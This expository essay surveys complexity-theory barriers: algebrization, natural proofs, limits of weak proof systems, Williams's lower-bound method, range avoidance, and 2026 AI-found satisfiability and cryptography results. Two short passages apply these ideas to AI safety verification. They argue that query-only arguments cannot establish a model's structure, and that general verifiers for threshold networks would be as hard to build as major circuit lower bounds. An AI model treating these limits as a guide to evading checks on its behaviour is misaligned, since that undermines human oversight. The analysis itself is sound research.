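By the late 1990s, complexity theorists had combined arithmetization with diagonalization to prove circuit lower bounds that do not relativize. In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson proved in *Algebrization* that the same combination could not settle P versus NP.

The protocol for IP = PSPACE fails relative to an oracle A at the step where the verifier needs to evaluate a low-degree extension of A. Algebrization lets the verifier query one. A low-degree extension of A is a family of polynomials over finite fields, written Ã, that agrees with A on strings of bits and in which no variable has an exponent above some fixed constant. For example, if an oracle for two-bit strings returns 0 on 00 and 1 on the other three, then x + y − xy is a low-degree extension of it. A program that can query Ã can ask for its value at points whose coordinates aren't bits, such as (5,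 7).

Access to Ã can be far more useful than access to A, because one query to Ã can replace a count over exponentially many strings. If every exponent is at most 1, querying Ã with all variables set to ½ and multiplying by 2ⁿ gives the number of strings for which A returns "yes", at least modulo the size of the field. In the example, the query gives ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. (Modulo 101, 51 plays the role of ½, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.)

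A result that class C is contained in class D algebrizes if C(A) is contained in D(Ã) for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã of A. A result that C is not contained in D algebrizes if C(Ã) is never contained in D(A). Only one class gets the extension, partly so that every relativizing result also algebrizes, and partly because Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove that IP = PSPACE would meet a stricter definition. Under their definition, the proof is easy because the verifier queries Ã in the last step and everything else stays the same.

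The table lists some of their results. MA is like NP except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error. NEXP and MA_EXP are the exponential-time versions of NP and MA. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors only on "yes" instances.

| Statement | Meaning | Is an algebrizing proof possible? |
|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | One untrusted prover can prove anything decidable in polynomial memory | Yes |
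| MIP = NEXP | Several provers who cannot communicate can prove anything in NEXP | Yes, if oracle queries have polynomial length |
| MA_EXP ⊄ P/poly | Some problem in MA_EXP has no polynomial-size circuits | Yes |
| P = NP or P ≠ NP | Certificates never help, or sometimes do | No, for either answer |
| P = RP | Fast algorithms of this kind don't need randomness | No |
| NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits | No |
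| NP has no linear-size circuits | Some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than n | No |

The barrier applies to results only slightly stronger than those already proved. Researchers had a superpolynomial lower bound for MA_EXP but not for NEXP, although the two classes look very similar.

The proof that no algebrizing argument can show P ≠ NP uses the oracle A from the 1975 theorem, which answers questions in PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can also compute Ã, the extension of A in which every exponent is at most 1, so NP(Ã) and P(A) both equal PSPACE.

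Ruling out an algebrizing proof that P = NP takes more work, because a program might use Ã to find the needle in the haystack. Suppose it queries t points and the answer is 0 each time. Each answer gives one linear equation for the polynomial's values at the 2ⁿ strings of bits, so fewer than 2ⁿ answers don't determine the polynomial. Aaronson and Wigderson show that for at least 2ⁿ − t of the strings, some polynomial with exponents of at most 2 is 1 at that string and 0 at every other string and every queried point. So the program may still need 2ⁿ queries. Allowing exponents of 2 is essential, because otherwise a single query at ½ would reveal whether there is a needle.

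No algebrizing proof can show that an efficient randomized algorithm learns every polynomial-size circuit, whether from queries or from uniformly random examples. This doesn't imply that any particular training procedure will fail on the tasks people care about, because the theorem only covers proofs that all small circuits are learnable.

Aaronson and Wigderson think arithmetization is too weak because it doesn't "open the black box wide enough". A typical proof turns a small formula into a polynomial, then treats the polynomial as a black box of low degree. It uses the formula's small size only to evaluate the polynomial efficiently. They also considered strengthening the method by taking extensions of extensions or by replacing numbers with matrices of moderate size. Neither is enough to prove P ≠ NP, although repeated extensions might still help with P versus RP or NEXP versus P/poly.

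### A gap in the definition

The definition of algebrization has a flaw: two algebrizing results can imply a result that does not algebrize. Suppose we tried to prove that NEXP is not contained in P/poly by finding a class C that is contained in NEXP but not in P/poly. Both steps might have algebrizing proofs, but the first would give a result about C(A) and the second a result about C(Ã), so they would not combine into a statement about NEXP with an oracle. The barrier therefore doesn't exclude a two-step proof of this kind.

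Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization*, avoid the problem with an axiom called Arithmetic Checkability. Under this axiom, every problem in NP has a checker that is an efficiently computable low-degree polynomial, which accepts a certificate if its value is not zero. The axiom holds for ordinary computation and for computation with some oracles, including arbitrarily powerful ones. They count a statement as algebrizing if it holds with every oracle that satisfies the axiom. Both classes now get the same oracle, so anything that follows from algebrizing statements is algebrizing too.

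The axiom gives a barrier without the logical gap, and most of the earlier conclusions still hold. It is enough to prove IP = PSPACE and the lower bound for MA_EXP, but not to settle P versus NP or whether randomness makes polynomial-time algorithms more powerful. The exception is MIP = NEXP, one of the main results of arithmetization, which does not follow from the axiom unless one limits the length of oracle queries.

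### Newer barriers

Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, report that every superpolynomial lower bound they know of against general circuits algebrizes. If so, algebrization still describes fairly well what current methods can prove about such circuits.

Their approach turns lower bounds into a search for a missing string. We can write any function on inputs of a given length as the string of its outputs, and list the strings of all functions that have small circuits. A function needs large circuits if its string is not on the list. To study algebrizing proofs, they use a method from Aaronson and Wigderson that splits the oracle A between two people, Alice and Bob. If every exponent in the polynomial Ã is at most 1, each value of Ã is a weighted sum of the values of A. Alice and Bob can then answer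 any query to Ã by each adding up the terms from their own half of A and exchanging the totals, so a problem that requires them to exchange a lot of information also requires many queries to Ã.

Alice and Bob can easily find a string missing from both of their lists by counting how many strings fall in each range and using binary search. Chen and colleagues therefore use a harder problem, in which Alice and Bob each get m strings of n bits and must find a string that differs from every bitwise XOR of one of Alice's strings with one of Bob's. A random guess is usually correct, but guesses that differ between runs do not define a single hard function. A randomized algorithm that gives the same answer in most runs needs at least on the order of m/n bits of communication.

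They use this to construct an oracle and an extension, with exponents of at most 1, for which every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in time 2^O(n) has circuits of linear size. So no algebrizing proof can show that such problems need circuits larger than linear size. Aaronson and Wigderson proved a similar theorem using an extension with exponents of 2. The new version also covers affine relativization, a 2018 refinement that avoids the logical gap by giving the extension to both classes.

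The known lower bound for MA with time 2^O(n) stops just short of half-exponential size, where a function h is half-exponential if h(h(n)) is about 2ⁿ. Chen and colleagues also prove that algebrizing methods cannot prove lower bounds beyond half-exponential size for a natural subclass that contains the hard problem from the existing proof. They leave open whether the limit applies to the whole class.

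*The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) strengthens the relativization barrier by restricting oracles to sparse ones, which accept only a few strings of each length. Adding such an oracle does not change whether the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes built on top of NP, is infinite. Sparse oracles can therefore show that some statements have no relativizing proof even if we assume that the hierarchy is infinite, as most complexity theorists believe.

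### An analogy for safety arguments

The reasoning behind relativization suggests a limit on safety arguments. A safety argument that uses only a model's answers to queries applies equally to any other black box that gives the same answers. It therefore cannot show that the model has a structural property, such as not containing a search, as with the two fan controllers described earlier.

The link to relativization is an analogy. The 1975 theorem compares what whole classes of programs can do with different oracles, while the point about the fan controllers needs no oracles and follows from the definition of a structural property. Both concern arguments that use too little information to distinguish a case where their conclusion is true from one where it is false.

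This limit still applies if a researcher has the network's weights but uses them only to compute its outputs, because the argument is then based only on queries, much as arithmetization uses a formula only to evaluate a polynomial. A proof about structure has to use the weights in another way, for example to work out what the intermediate values represent and how they affect the output.

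## What does the natural proofs barrier rule out?

After 1975, complexity theorists who wanted to get past relativization turned from programs to circuits, because they could analyse a circuit gate by gate instead of treating it as a black box. This led to many lower bounds in the 1980s, including the proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but none came close to showing that an NP problem lies outside P/poly. The natural proofs barrier, which dates from 1994, offers an explanation. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, argue that nearly all of these proofs contain an efficient test for hard functions, and prove that no such test can work against general circuits if cryptography is as secure as most researchers believe.

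### Three conditions on a property

The truth table of a function of n bits lists its output on every input, so it is a string of 2ⁿ bits. The parity of two bits, for example, has the truth table 0110. To prove a lower bound, one typically chooses a property of truth tables, shows that no function with small circuits has it, and then shows that the function of interest does. The barrier applies when the property meets three conditions:

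- It is constructive if an algorithm can decide from the truth table whether a function has the property in time 2^O(n), which is polynomial in the length of the table.
- It is large if at least a 2^−O(n) share of all functions of n bits have it.
- It is useful if no function with polynomial-size circuits has it, at least once n is large enough.

The first two conditions are lenient. When n is 20, the table has about a million entries, and the algorithm could take a million squared or even a million cubed steps. At that size, a property that only one function in a million has would be large enough. A property also meets both conditions if some part of it is constructive and large.

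### The parity proof meets them

Suppose we fix most of the inputs of an AC0 circuit at random. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 as soon as one of its inputs is 1, so many gates become constant. The proofs that parity is not in AC0 show that repeating this step removes the circuit's layers one by one. If the circuit is small, some way of fixing all but m of its inputs makes its output constant, where m depends on n and on the circuit's size and depth.

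A function therefore has the property if fixing all but m of its inputs never makes it constant. The property is useful against AC0, and parity has it because flipping any unfixed input flips the output.

The property is large. For example, when n = 20 and m = 6, there are about 635 million ways to choose the six free inputs and fix the other 14. Each leaves 64 entries of the truth table, and a random function is constant on them with probability 2⁻⁶³. So the chance that a random function lacks the property is less than one in ten billion.

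The property is also constructive, because an algorithm can check all 635 million cases by looking up 64 entries for each. That takes about 40 billion lookups, less than the square of the table's length. For any n there are at most 3ⁿ cases, since each input is 0, 1 or free.

The proof therefore shows more than that parity is hard for AC0. It supplies a test for hardness that almost every function passes.

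A constant-depth circuit of size polynomial in 2ⁿ can carry out this test, and Razborov and Rudich use this to prove a small barrier that depends on no assumption. AC0 circuits with parity gates can compute functions that look random to every test of this kind, so no such test can give lower bounds against these circuits. Researchers proved those bounds in the 1980s, but their proofs need a more powerful test, which computes the rank of a large matrix.

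### Why so many proofs are natural

Some arguments do not look natural at first. Razborov and Rudich found a natural property in Roman Smolensky's proof that AC0 circuits with gates that count modulo 3 cannot compute parity, although the proof seems to depend on a peculiarity of parity, which is the product of all the variables if we write the two bit values as 1 and −1. From any function f, one can construct a space of polynomials modulo 3, and f has the property if the dimension of this space is at least three quarters of the maximum. Linear algebra can check the dimension efficiently. For every f, either f or the XOR of f with parity has the property, so at least half of all functions have it.

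There is also a general reason to expect largeness. Many lower bounds use a measure μ that is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and for which μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) are at most μ(f) + μ(g). The number of variable occurrences in the smallest formula for a function is one such measure. For any functions f and g,

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

If g is random, the four parts g, NOT g XOR f, NOT g and g XOR f are each individually uniformly random functions. Suppose μ(f) = t but more than three quarters of all functions had μ below t/4. Each part would then have less than a one in four chance of having μ at or above t/4, so for some g all four would be below t/4. By the formula above, μ(f) would be less than t, a contradiction. So if a large value of μ(f) proves that f is hard, at least a quarter of all functions have a value of at least μ(f)/4.

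The evidence for constructivity is only empirical. Razborov and Rudich observe that the properties mathematicians use in combinatorics nearly always have tests this fast, and that nobody really knows how to work with properties that are harder to test.

The natural proofs barrier does not apply to every proof. Researchers have proved strong lower bounds for circuits without NOT gates, but nobody has found a workable notion of a random function for that setting, so it is unclear what largeness would mean. Shannon's counting argument uses the property of needing large circuits. This property is large and useful but has no known fast test. The barrier also does not apply to diagonalization.

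### A natural property breaks pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is an efficiently computable function, chosen by a short secret key, that no efficient test can tell from a random one. One can build it from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. On input 101, the function applies G to the key and keeps the right half of the result, applies G to that and keeps the left half, then applies G again and keeps the right half. It outputs the first bit of the final string. An n-bit input takes n applications of G, so the function has polynomial-size circuits.

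Suppose some property is constructive, large and useful against P/poly, and let A be the algorithm that tests for it.

1. Whatever the key, the pseudorandom function has polynomial-size circuits. Since the property is useful, A always answers "no" on its truth table.
2. Since the property is large, A answers "yes" on the truth table of a random function with probability at least 2^−O(n).
3. A therefore tells pseudorandom functions from random ones in time 2^O(n), with an advantage of at least 2^−O(n).

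A is a meaningful attack even though it takes time exponential in the input length n just to read the truth table. The function's security depends on the key length k, and we can choose a key much longer than the input.

Suppose that breaking the function takes at least 2^(k^(1/2)) steps, where k is the key length in bits, and choose k = n³. The circuits' size is still polynomial in n, because a polynomial in n³ is also a polynomial in n. Breaking the function now takes at least 2^(n^1.5) steps, which eventually exceeds A's running time of 2^O(n), so no such A can exist under this assumption. For example, if A takes 2^(10n) steps and n is 400, the key has 64 million bits and A takes 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, but a successful attack must take at least 2⁸⁰⁰⁰.

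Other exponents work too. Razborov and Rudich mention a generator based on discrete logarithms that researchers believed to have security 2^(k^(1/3)), and k = n⁴ is enough for that generator. In general, if some generator has security 2^(k^ε) for a fixed ε > 0, then no natural property is useful against P/poly. But if, for example, every generator could be broken in time 2^((log k)²), no polynomial key length would be enough, and this proof of the barrier would fail.

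If strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, a proof that some NP problem lies outside P/poly must use a property that is very rare or very hard to test. Some recent lower bounds against weaker classes avoid natural properties.

One version of the theorem needs no assumption. Avi Wigderson pointed out that no natural proof can show that discrete logarithms need exponential-size circuits. If they do need them, one can use discrete logarithms to build pseudorandom functions, which the natural property in the proof would break. If they don't, the statement is false and has no proof.

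### Pseudorandom functions in TC0

The argument applies to any circuit class that contains strong pseudorandom functions. Naor and Reingold's *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* (2004) shows that such functions probably exist even in TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold networks.

Their key consists of a prime P, a number g whose powers modulo P repeat with a large prime period Q, and random numbers a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ modulo Q. On the input x₁...xₙ, the function's value is

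g^(a₀ × the product of all aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) modulo P.

In a toy example, P = 23, g = 2 and Q = 11, with a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 5 and a₃ = 7. On the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 2 × 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11. The value is 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23. A final hashing step turns such values into random-looking bits.

The security proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ for random a and b cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. A similar construction is secure if it is hard to factor products of two large primes of a certain kind.

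Constant depth is enough because the circuit for a given key can have g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on built in. It first multiplies the selected aᵢ to get the exponent, then multiplies the built-in powers that correspond to the 1s in the exponent's binary form. In the example, 9 is 1001 in binary, so the circuit multiplies 2⁸, which is 3 modulo 23, by 2 and gets 6. Threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can multiply many numbers together, so the whole computation is in TC0. Naor and Reingold reduced the depth to five, and Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later reduced it to four. Depth two is impossible, and depth three was still open in 2004.

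If either assumption holds against attacks that take subexponential time, then no natural proof can show that an explicit function lies outside TC0. This barrier is much stronger than the one for P/poly, and it may help explain why nobody has yet shown that TC0 is smaller than P.

### Natural properties give learning algorithms

If a class contains pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function in it, because an algorithm that predicted a pseudorandom function would distinguish it from a random one. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) proves a kind of converse, that a natural property useful against a class gives an algorithm for learning that class.

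The learner can ask for the value of an unknown function f on any input, and has to produce a circuit that agrees with f on most inputs. It uses a generator by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson, which stretches a short random seed by applying f to many overlapping parts of it. Suppose f takes 11 bits. The method then works roughly as follows:

1. Arrange a seed of 121 random bits in an 11 × 11 grid. For each polynomial q of degree at most 2 modulo 11, select the 11 grid positions (x, q(x)). There are 1,331 such selections, and any two share at most two positions, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points.
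2. Apply f to the 11 seed bits in each selection. This gives 1,331 output bits, and we can treat the first 1,024 as the truth table of a function of 10 bits.
3. If f has small circuits, so does this new function, because a circuit can pick out the right seed bits and apply f to them. The new function therefore never has the natural property, whereas a fair share of random functions do. So the test for the property can tell the generator's output from random bits.
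4. A standard argument then finds an output bit that the test helps to predict from the earlier ones. That bit is f(x), where x is the 11 seed bits in one selection. Fix the other 110 seed bits. Each earlier output now depends on at most two bits of x, so the learner can replace it with a table of four entries, which it fills in by querying f. The result is a circuit that predicts f(x) slightly better than a coin toss.

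The learner runs the procedure on a more complicated function built from many copies of f. The learner can then convert even a slight advantage in predicting that function into a circuit that computes f correctly on most inputs.

Nisan and Wigderson designed the generator to produce random-looking output from hard functions. Carmosino and colleagues call their use of it "play-to-lose" because they apply it to an easy function f so that it fails, then use the way it fails to find a circuit for f.

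The learner's speed depends on how strong the lower bound is. A natural property useful against circuits of size 2^Ω(n) gives a learner that runs in polynomial time. For size 2^(n^α) with α < 1, the learner runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent is a power of log n. If the property is useful only against polynomial-size circuits, the learner runs in subexponential time.

The lower bounds by Razborov and Smolensky for AC0 with gates that count modulo a prime p fall into the middle case. Carmosino and colleagues used them to obtain the first learning algorithm of any kind for these circuits, which runs in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm has to choose its own queries, and its error is measured over uniformly random inputs. The method also needs a class that contains AC0 with these gates, because plain AC0 circuits cannot compute which seed positions belong to each selection.

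Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam later extended the result to a dichotomy, as *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) recounts. Roughly, either a circuit class contains strong pseudorandom functions or a nontrivial algorithm can learn it. A natural proof of strong lower bounds against TC0 would therefore also provide a method for learning every constant-depth threshold network from queries, including the networks that compute the functions of Naor and Reingold.

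### Does the assumption survive 2026?

The barrier assumes that pseudorandom functions with security 2^(k^ε) exist, which nobody has proved. In 2026, AI systems refuted one well-known hardness assumption and found weaknesses in real cryptography.

The assumption that fell was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses has a satisfying input. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI announced a proof in October that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem for clauses of any fixed length in time

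2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, notes.

The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the factor that multiplies n is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. For large n, the exponent stays above n^0.99.

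An attack on a pseudorandom function with a k-bit key shows how much faster an algorithm would have to be to threaten the barrier. The attacker asks for the function's value on 2k inputs, then checks whether any key produces all the answers. For a random function, the probability that some key does is at most 2ᵏ × 2⁻²ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ. Checking for such a key is an NP problem, with the key as the certificate, so the attacker can translate it into 3-SAT. But the translation uses roughly one variable for each gate in each copy of the function's circuit.

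With a key of 1,000 bits and a circuit of a million gates, the 2,000 queries produce a formula with about two billion variables. Again ignoring constants, the new algorithm would need about 2^(1.8 billion) steps, far more than the attacker would need to try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys.

By contrast, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), with an exponent below every fixed power of n, would leave no pseudorandom function secure enough for the barrier. The number of variables is polynomial in k, so the attack would take time 2^(k^o(1)), which is less than 2^(k^ε) for every ε > 0. Computational Complexity points out that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require this running time, and that OpenAI's result is not close to achieving it. The refutation does not even speed up the best algorithms for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds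 too many variables.

The refutation shows that a hypothesis can support a large body of research for decades and still be false, which is some reason to be less confident in other unproved assumptions, including this one.

The November results concern lattice cryptography, much of which relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Structured versions of this problem add algebraic regularity to the equations to make cryptosystems more efficient. Researchers have built low-depth pseudorandom functions from both versions, so the barrier could instead be based on the assumption that these problems are hard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some of the structured problems. Anthropic reported no better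 attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptosystems, and no better quantum attacks on the unstructured ones.

The new algorithm leaves the barrier intact, because constructive properties are defined in terms of ordinary algorithms. Quantum computers could already break the functions of Naor and Reingold in polynomial time, and this doesn't affect the barrier either. The new algorithm would matter if we also allowed tests that run on a quantum computer. Pseudorandom functions based on the affected lattice problems could not support a barrier against such tests, because the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is less than 2^(k^ε). Functions based on unstructured lattices still could, and CIRG considers other findings in the same collection to be evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

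In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. This latest news is harder to assess because the companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

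Their call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key systems. Most of these rely on factoring or discrete logarithms, as do the functions of Naor and Reingold, so the findings could conceivably affect the best-known argument that the barrier extends to TC0. However, a faster attack would not by itself undermine that argument. If an attack reduced the security from 2^(k^1/3) to 2^(k^1/10), the proof would still work with keys of n¹¹ bits. Only an attack that takes less than 2^(k^ε) for every ε > 0 would rule these functions out, and even then lattice-based functions could replace them. For P/poly, any sufficiently secure generator is enough.

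### Lower bounds that weak formal systems cannot prove

Logicians also state limits on proofs by fixing a formal system of axioms and rules and asking whether it can prove a given lower bound. They usually choose systems of bounded arithmetic, weak versions of ordinary arithmetic restricted to reasoning about concepts of limited computational complexity. Razborov showed that in some of these systems, any proof of a superpolynomial lower bound for general circuits can be turned into a natural proof. Therefore, if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, these systems cannot prove such bounds, even if the bounds are true.

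One can also write the claim that a particular function has no circuit of size s as a logical formula, and ask how long its shortest proof is. The strength of a proof system depends on what each line may contain. In Extended Frege, one of the strongest systems studied, the lines are essentially Boolean circuits. Jan Krajíček and Razborov conjecture that Extended Frege has no polynomial-size proof of a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any function. "Polynomial-size" here means polynomial in the length of the formula, which is already exponential in n.

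This conjecture is open, but researchers have proved similar statements for much weaker proof systems without any cryptographic assumption. Garlík and colleagues recently proved one about algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply. They showed that polynomial calculus resolution, a proof system whose lines are polynomials written out term by term, has no short proof of a superpolynomial lower bound on the algebraic circuit size of any polynomial over the field with two elements.

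For somewhat stronger systems, even the first step is hard. Attempts to prove lower bounds for AC0[p]-Frege, whose proof lines are constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a prime p, have failed for more than three decades. Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret, in *AC0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove ...* (2026), give formulas that have no polynomial-size proofs in this system, for infinitely many sizes. The formulas express that certain algebraic lower bounds are themselves hard to prove. It is still open whether the formulas are true, and if they are false, they trivially have no proofs.

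Their proof develops an idea by Santhanam and Tzameret, who considered a sequence of formulas where each expresses that the previous one has no short proof. If a formula has a proof, it is true, so the previous formula has no short proof. If it has no proof, it has no short one. So at least one of any two neighbouring formulas has no short proof.

Fixing a formal system also avoids problems with natural proofs that Garlík and colleagues describe. It is often unclear whether an argument is natural, because it can be hard to identify the property it uses and to separate this from the proof that a specific function has the property. Smolensky's proof is an example. Razborov and Rudich acknowledge the vagueness, and their theorem is about natural properties rather than natural proofs. They define natural properties precisely.

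The barrier also doesn't cover proofs that are only partly natural. Someone might give a natural proof of a statement A and then derive a strong lower bound B from A by other means. If a formal system can prove that A implies B but cannot prove B, then it cannot prove A either, so this approach fails in that system.

The drawback is that someone has to work out which system an existing argument needs. Garlík and colleagues do this for recent lower bounds on constant-depth algebraic circuits that compute the permanent, a polynomial that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. The original argument uses logarithms and approximations to 1/√2, which a weak system cannot handle directly. They show that the argument can still be carried out in VNC², a system for reasoning about concepts computable by circuits of depth proportional to (log n)². If somebody proved that VNC² cannot establish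 a stronger lower bound, we would know that the methods in this argument cannot establish it either, without having to decide whether those methods are natural.

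## How were recent circuit lower bounds proved despite the barriers?

A barrier applies only to arguments that meet every condition in its definition, so a proof can avoid it by not meeting one of them. Since 2010, complexity theorists have done this mainly by combining diagonalization, which had seemed exhausted after 1975, with algorithms that analyze the internal structure of circuits. The results concern either very large classes of problems or restricted circuits, and none separates P from NP.

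### From faster search to lower bounds

In 2010 Ryan Williams showed how to turn an algorithm into a lower bound. The algorithm must decide whether a given circuit from some class outputs 1 on at least one input, which is the satisfiability problem for that class. Trying every input to a circuit with n inputs takes about 2ⁿ steps. If an algorithm is faster than this by more than any polynomial factor on all polynomial-size circuits in the class, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits of that class. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, so its certificates can be around 2ⁿ bits long.

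The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits in the class. By an earlier theorem, the easy witness lemma, every "yes" answer then has a certificate with a short description. The description is a polynomial-size circuit W that outputs the ith bit of the certificate when given i.
2. Choose a problem that a program can solve in time 2ⁿ by guessing a certificate and checking it, but that no such program can solve much faster. Diagonalization supplies one, through a version of the time hierarchy theorem for programs that guess.
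3. Translate the input into a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses. The formula is too long to write down, but a small circuit can output its ith clause when given i.
4. Guess W, and build a circuit D that takes i, finds the ith clause, looks up the clause's three variables with three copies of W, and outputs 1 if the clause is false. W describes a valid certificate exactly when D never outputs 1.
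5. Run the satisfiability algorithm on D, which has only slightly more than n inputs. The whole procedure takes well under 2ⁿ steps, which contradicts the choice of problem.

If n is 100, the certificate has about 10³⁰ bits, but W might have only a million gates. Guessing W therefore takes little time, and nearly all the computation goes into checking D.

In 2011, Williams applied the method to ACC0, which is AC0 with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number m. Smolensky's proof covers prime m, but for m = 6, nobody had ruled out that depth-three circuits of such gates solve every problem in NEXP.

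His satisfiability algorithm starts from an older theorem that any ACC0 circuit can be rewritten as g(h(x)), where h is a polynomial with not too many terms and g is a simple function of a single number. The algorithm can evaluate h at all 2ⁿ inputs together by repeated addition, using only about n additions per input. For example, for a + bx + cy + dxy, two rounds of additions turn the coefficients a, b, c, d into the four values a, a + b, a + c and a + b + c + d.

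So far this is no faster than trying every input. To save time, Williams first removes k of the inputs by taking the OR of 2ᵏ copies of the circuit, one for each way of fixing those k inputs. The new circuit is still in ACC0, has n − k inputs, and outputs 1 on some input exactly when the original does. Evaluating it on every input takes about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, as long as the copies don't make h too long. For polynomial-size circuits, k can be a small fixed power of n, which saves much more time than the method needs.

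It follows that NEXP is not contained in ACC0. The argument avoids the relativization and algebrization barriers because its rewriting step works through the circuit gate by gate and would fail if some gates were oracles. The hard problem comes from diagonalization, so the proof never identifies a property shared by a large fraction of functions. Williams later proved that such results cannot avoid constructivity. For the usual circuit classes, a lower bound for NEXP is equivalent to having an efficient test (with a little extra advice) that rejects every function with small circuits and accepts at least one other function. His proof therefore drops the largeness condition. It is also unclear whether ACC0 contains pseudorandom functions, so the natural proofs barrier may never have applied to it.

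In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams proved a lower bound for a problem solvable in nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, rather than exponential time. The old easy witness lemma works only for NEXP, so they proved a new one for problems with much shorter certificates. Combined with the same ACC0 algorithm, the new lemma shows that some problem solvable in nondeterministic time n^((log n)^c), for a constant c, has no polynomial-size ACC0 circuits, even if the circuits have a layer of threshold gates at the inputs.

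### What the new 3-SAT algorithm adds

The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 are satisfiability algorithms, so Williams's method applies to them too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm, which the method can use directly. The algorithm also counts satisfying inputs.

To test a circuit with s gates and n inputs, one can translate it into a 3-SAT formula with s + n variables and up to three clauses per gate. If s is 10n, the formula has 11n variables, and the new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, which is eventually far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to try all inputs. If we ignore the hidden constant in OpenAI's running time, the algorithm is faster only when n exceeds roughly 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰, but a lower bound for circuit families just requires the saving to appear eventually.

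The circuit D must also stay small. It contains the circuit that produces the formula's clauses, which in older constructions could have far more than a linear number of gates. *Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2013) gave a translation in which each bit of the clause's description depends on only a constant number of bits of i, so this part adds only a linear number of gates to the copies of W. Their theorem implied that if the exponential time hypothesis is false, some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits. E^NP is the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with an oracle for NP. A program with this oracle can find the alphabetically first certificate, so the method doesn't need the easy witness lemma, which would lose too much to give a linear bound.

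That lower bound is now a theorem. With OpenAI's running time, the same argument rules out circuits of size up to about a small constant times n√(log n) / log log n. This is only slightly larger than linear, but before October nobody could rule out that all of E^NP has linear-size circuits. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses algorithms that count solutions to derive lower bounds for circuits with larger sets of gates.

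By contrast, whether NEXP is contained in TC0 still appears to be open. Williams's method would need a satisfiability algorithm that beats 2ⁿ by more than a polynomial factor on every constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit. The new algorithm does not do this, because a threshold circuit with n² gates becomes a formula with at least n² variables, on which the algorithm takes far more than 2ⁿ steps.

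Such an algorithm would also be a safety tool. If an output of 1 means that a network has done something forbidden, the algorithm decides whether any input triggers it. A general verifier for shallow threshold networks would therefore imply that NEXP is not in TC0, even if it was only slightly faster than exhaustive testing. Proving a verifier correct and fast on all these networks is thus at least as hard as proving that lower bound, which complexity theorists have failed to do for decades. Such a verifier may still exist, since most of them expect the lower bound to be true. A verifier that works on only some networks, or a proof about a single network, would not imply the lower bound.

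### Finding strings that a circuit never outputs

Other results give much larger bounds for much larger classes. They rely on range avoidance, the problem of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs, when the circuit has more output bits than input bits. For example, a circuit that maps the bits a and b to a, b and a XOR b outputs only 000, 011, 101 and 110, so 001 is a solution. At least half of all strings of the output length are solutions, but confirming one requires showing that no input produces it.

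A lower bound comes from the case where the circuit takes a description of another circuit, with n inputs and s gates, and outputs that second circuit's truth table. The description has about s log s bits and the table has 2ⁿ bits. A string that is never output is the truth table of a function that no circuit with s gates computes. This works for s up to about 2ⁿ/n, close to Shannon's bound for almost all functions. A procedure that always finds the same missing string defines one specific hard function.

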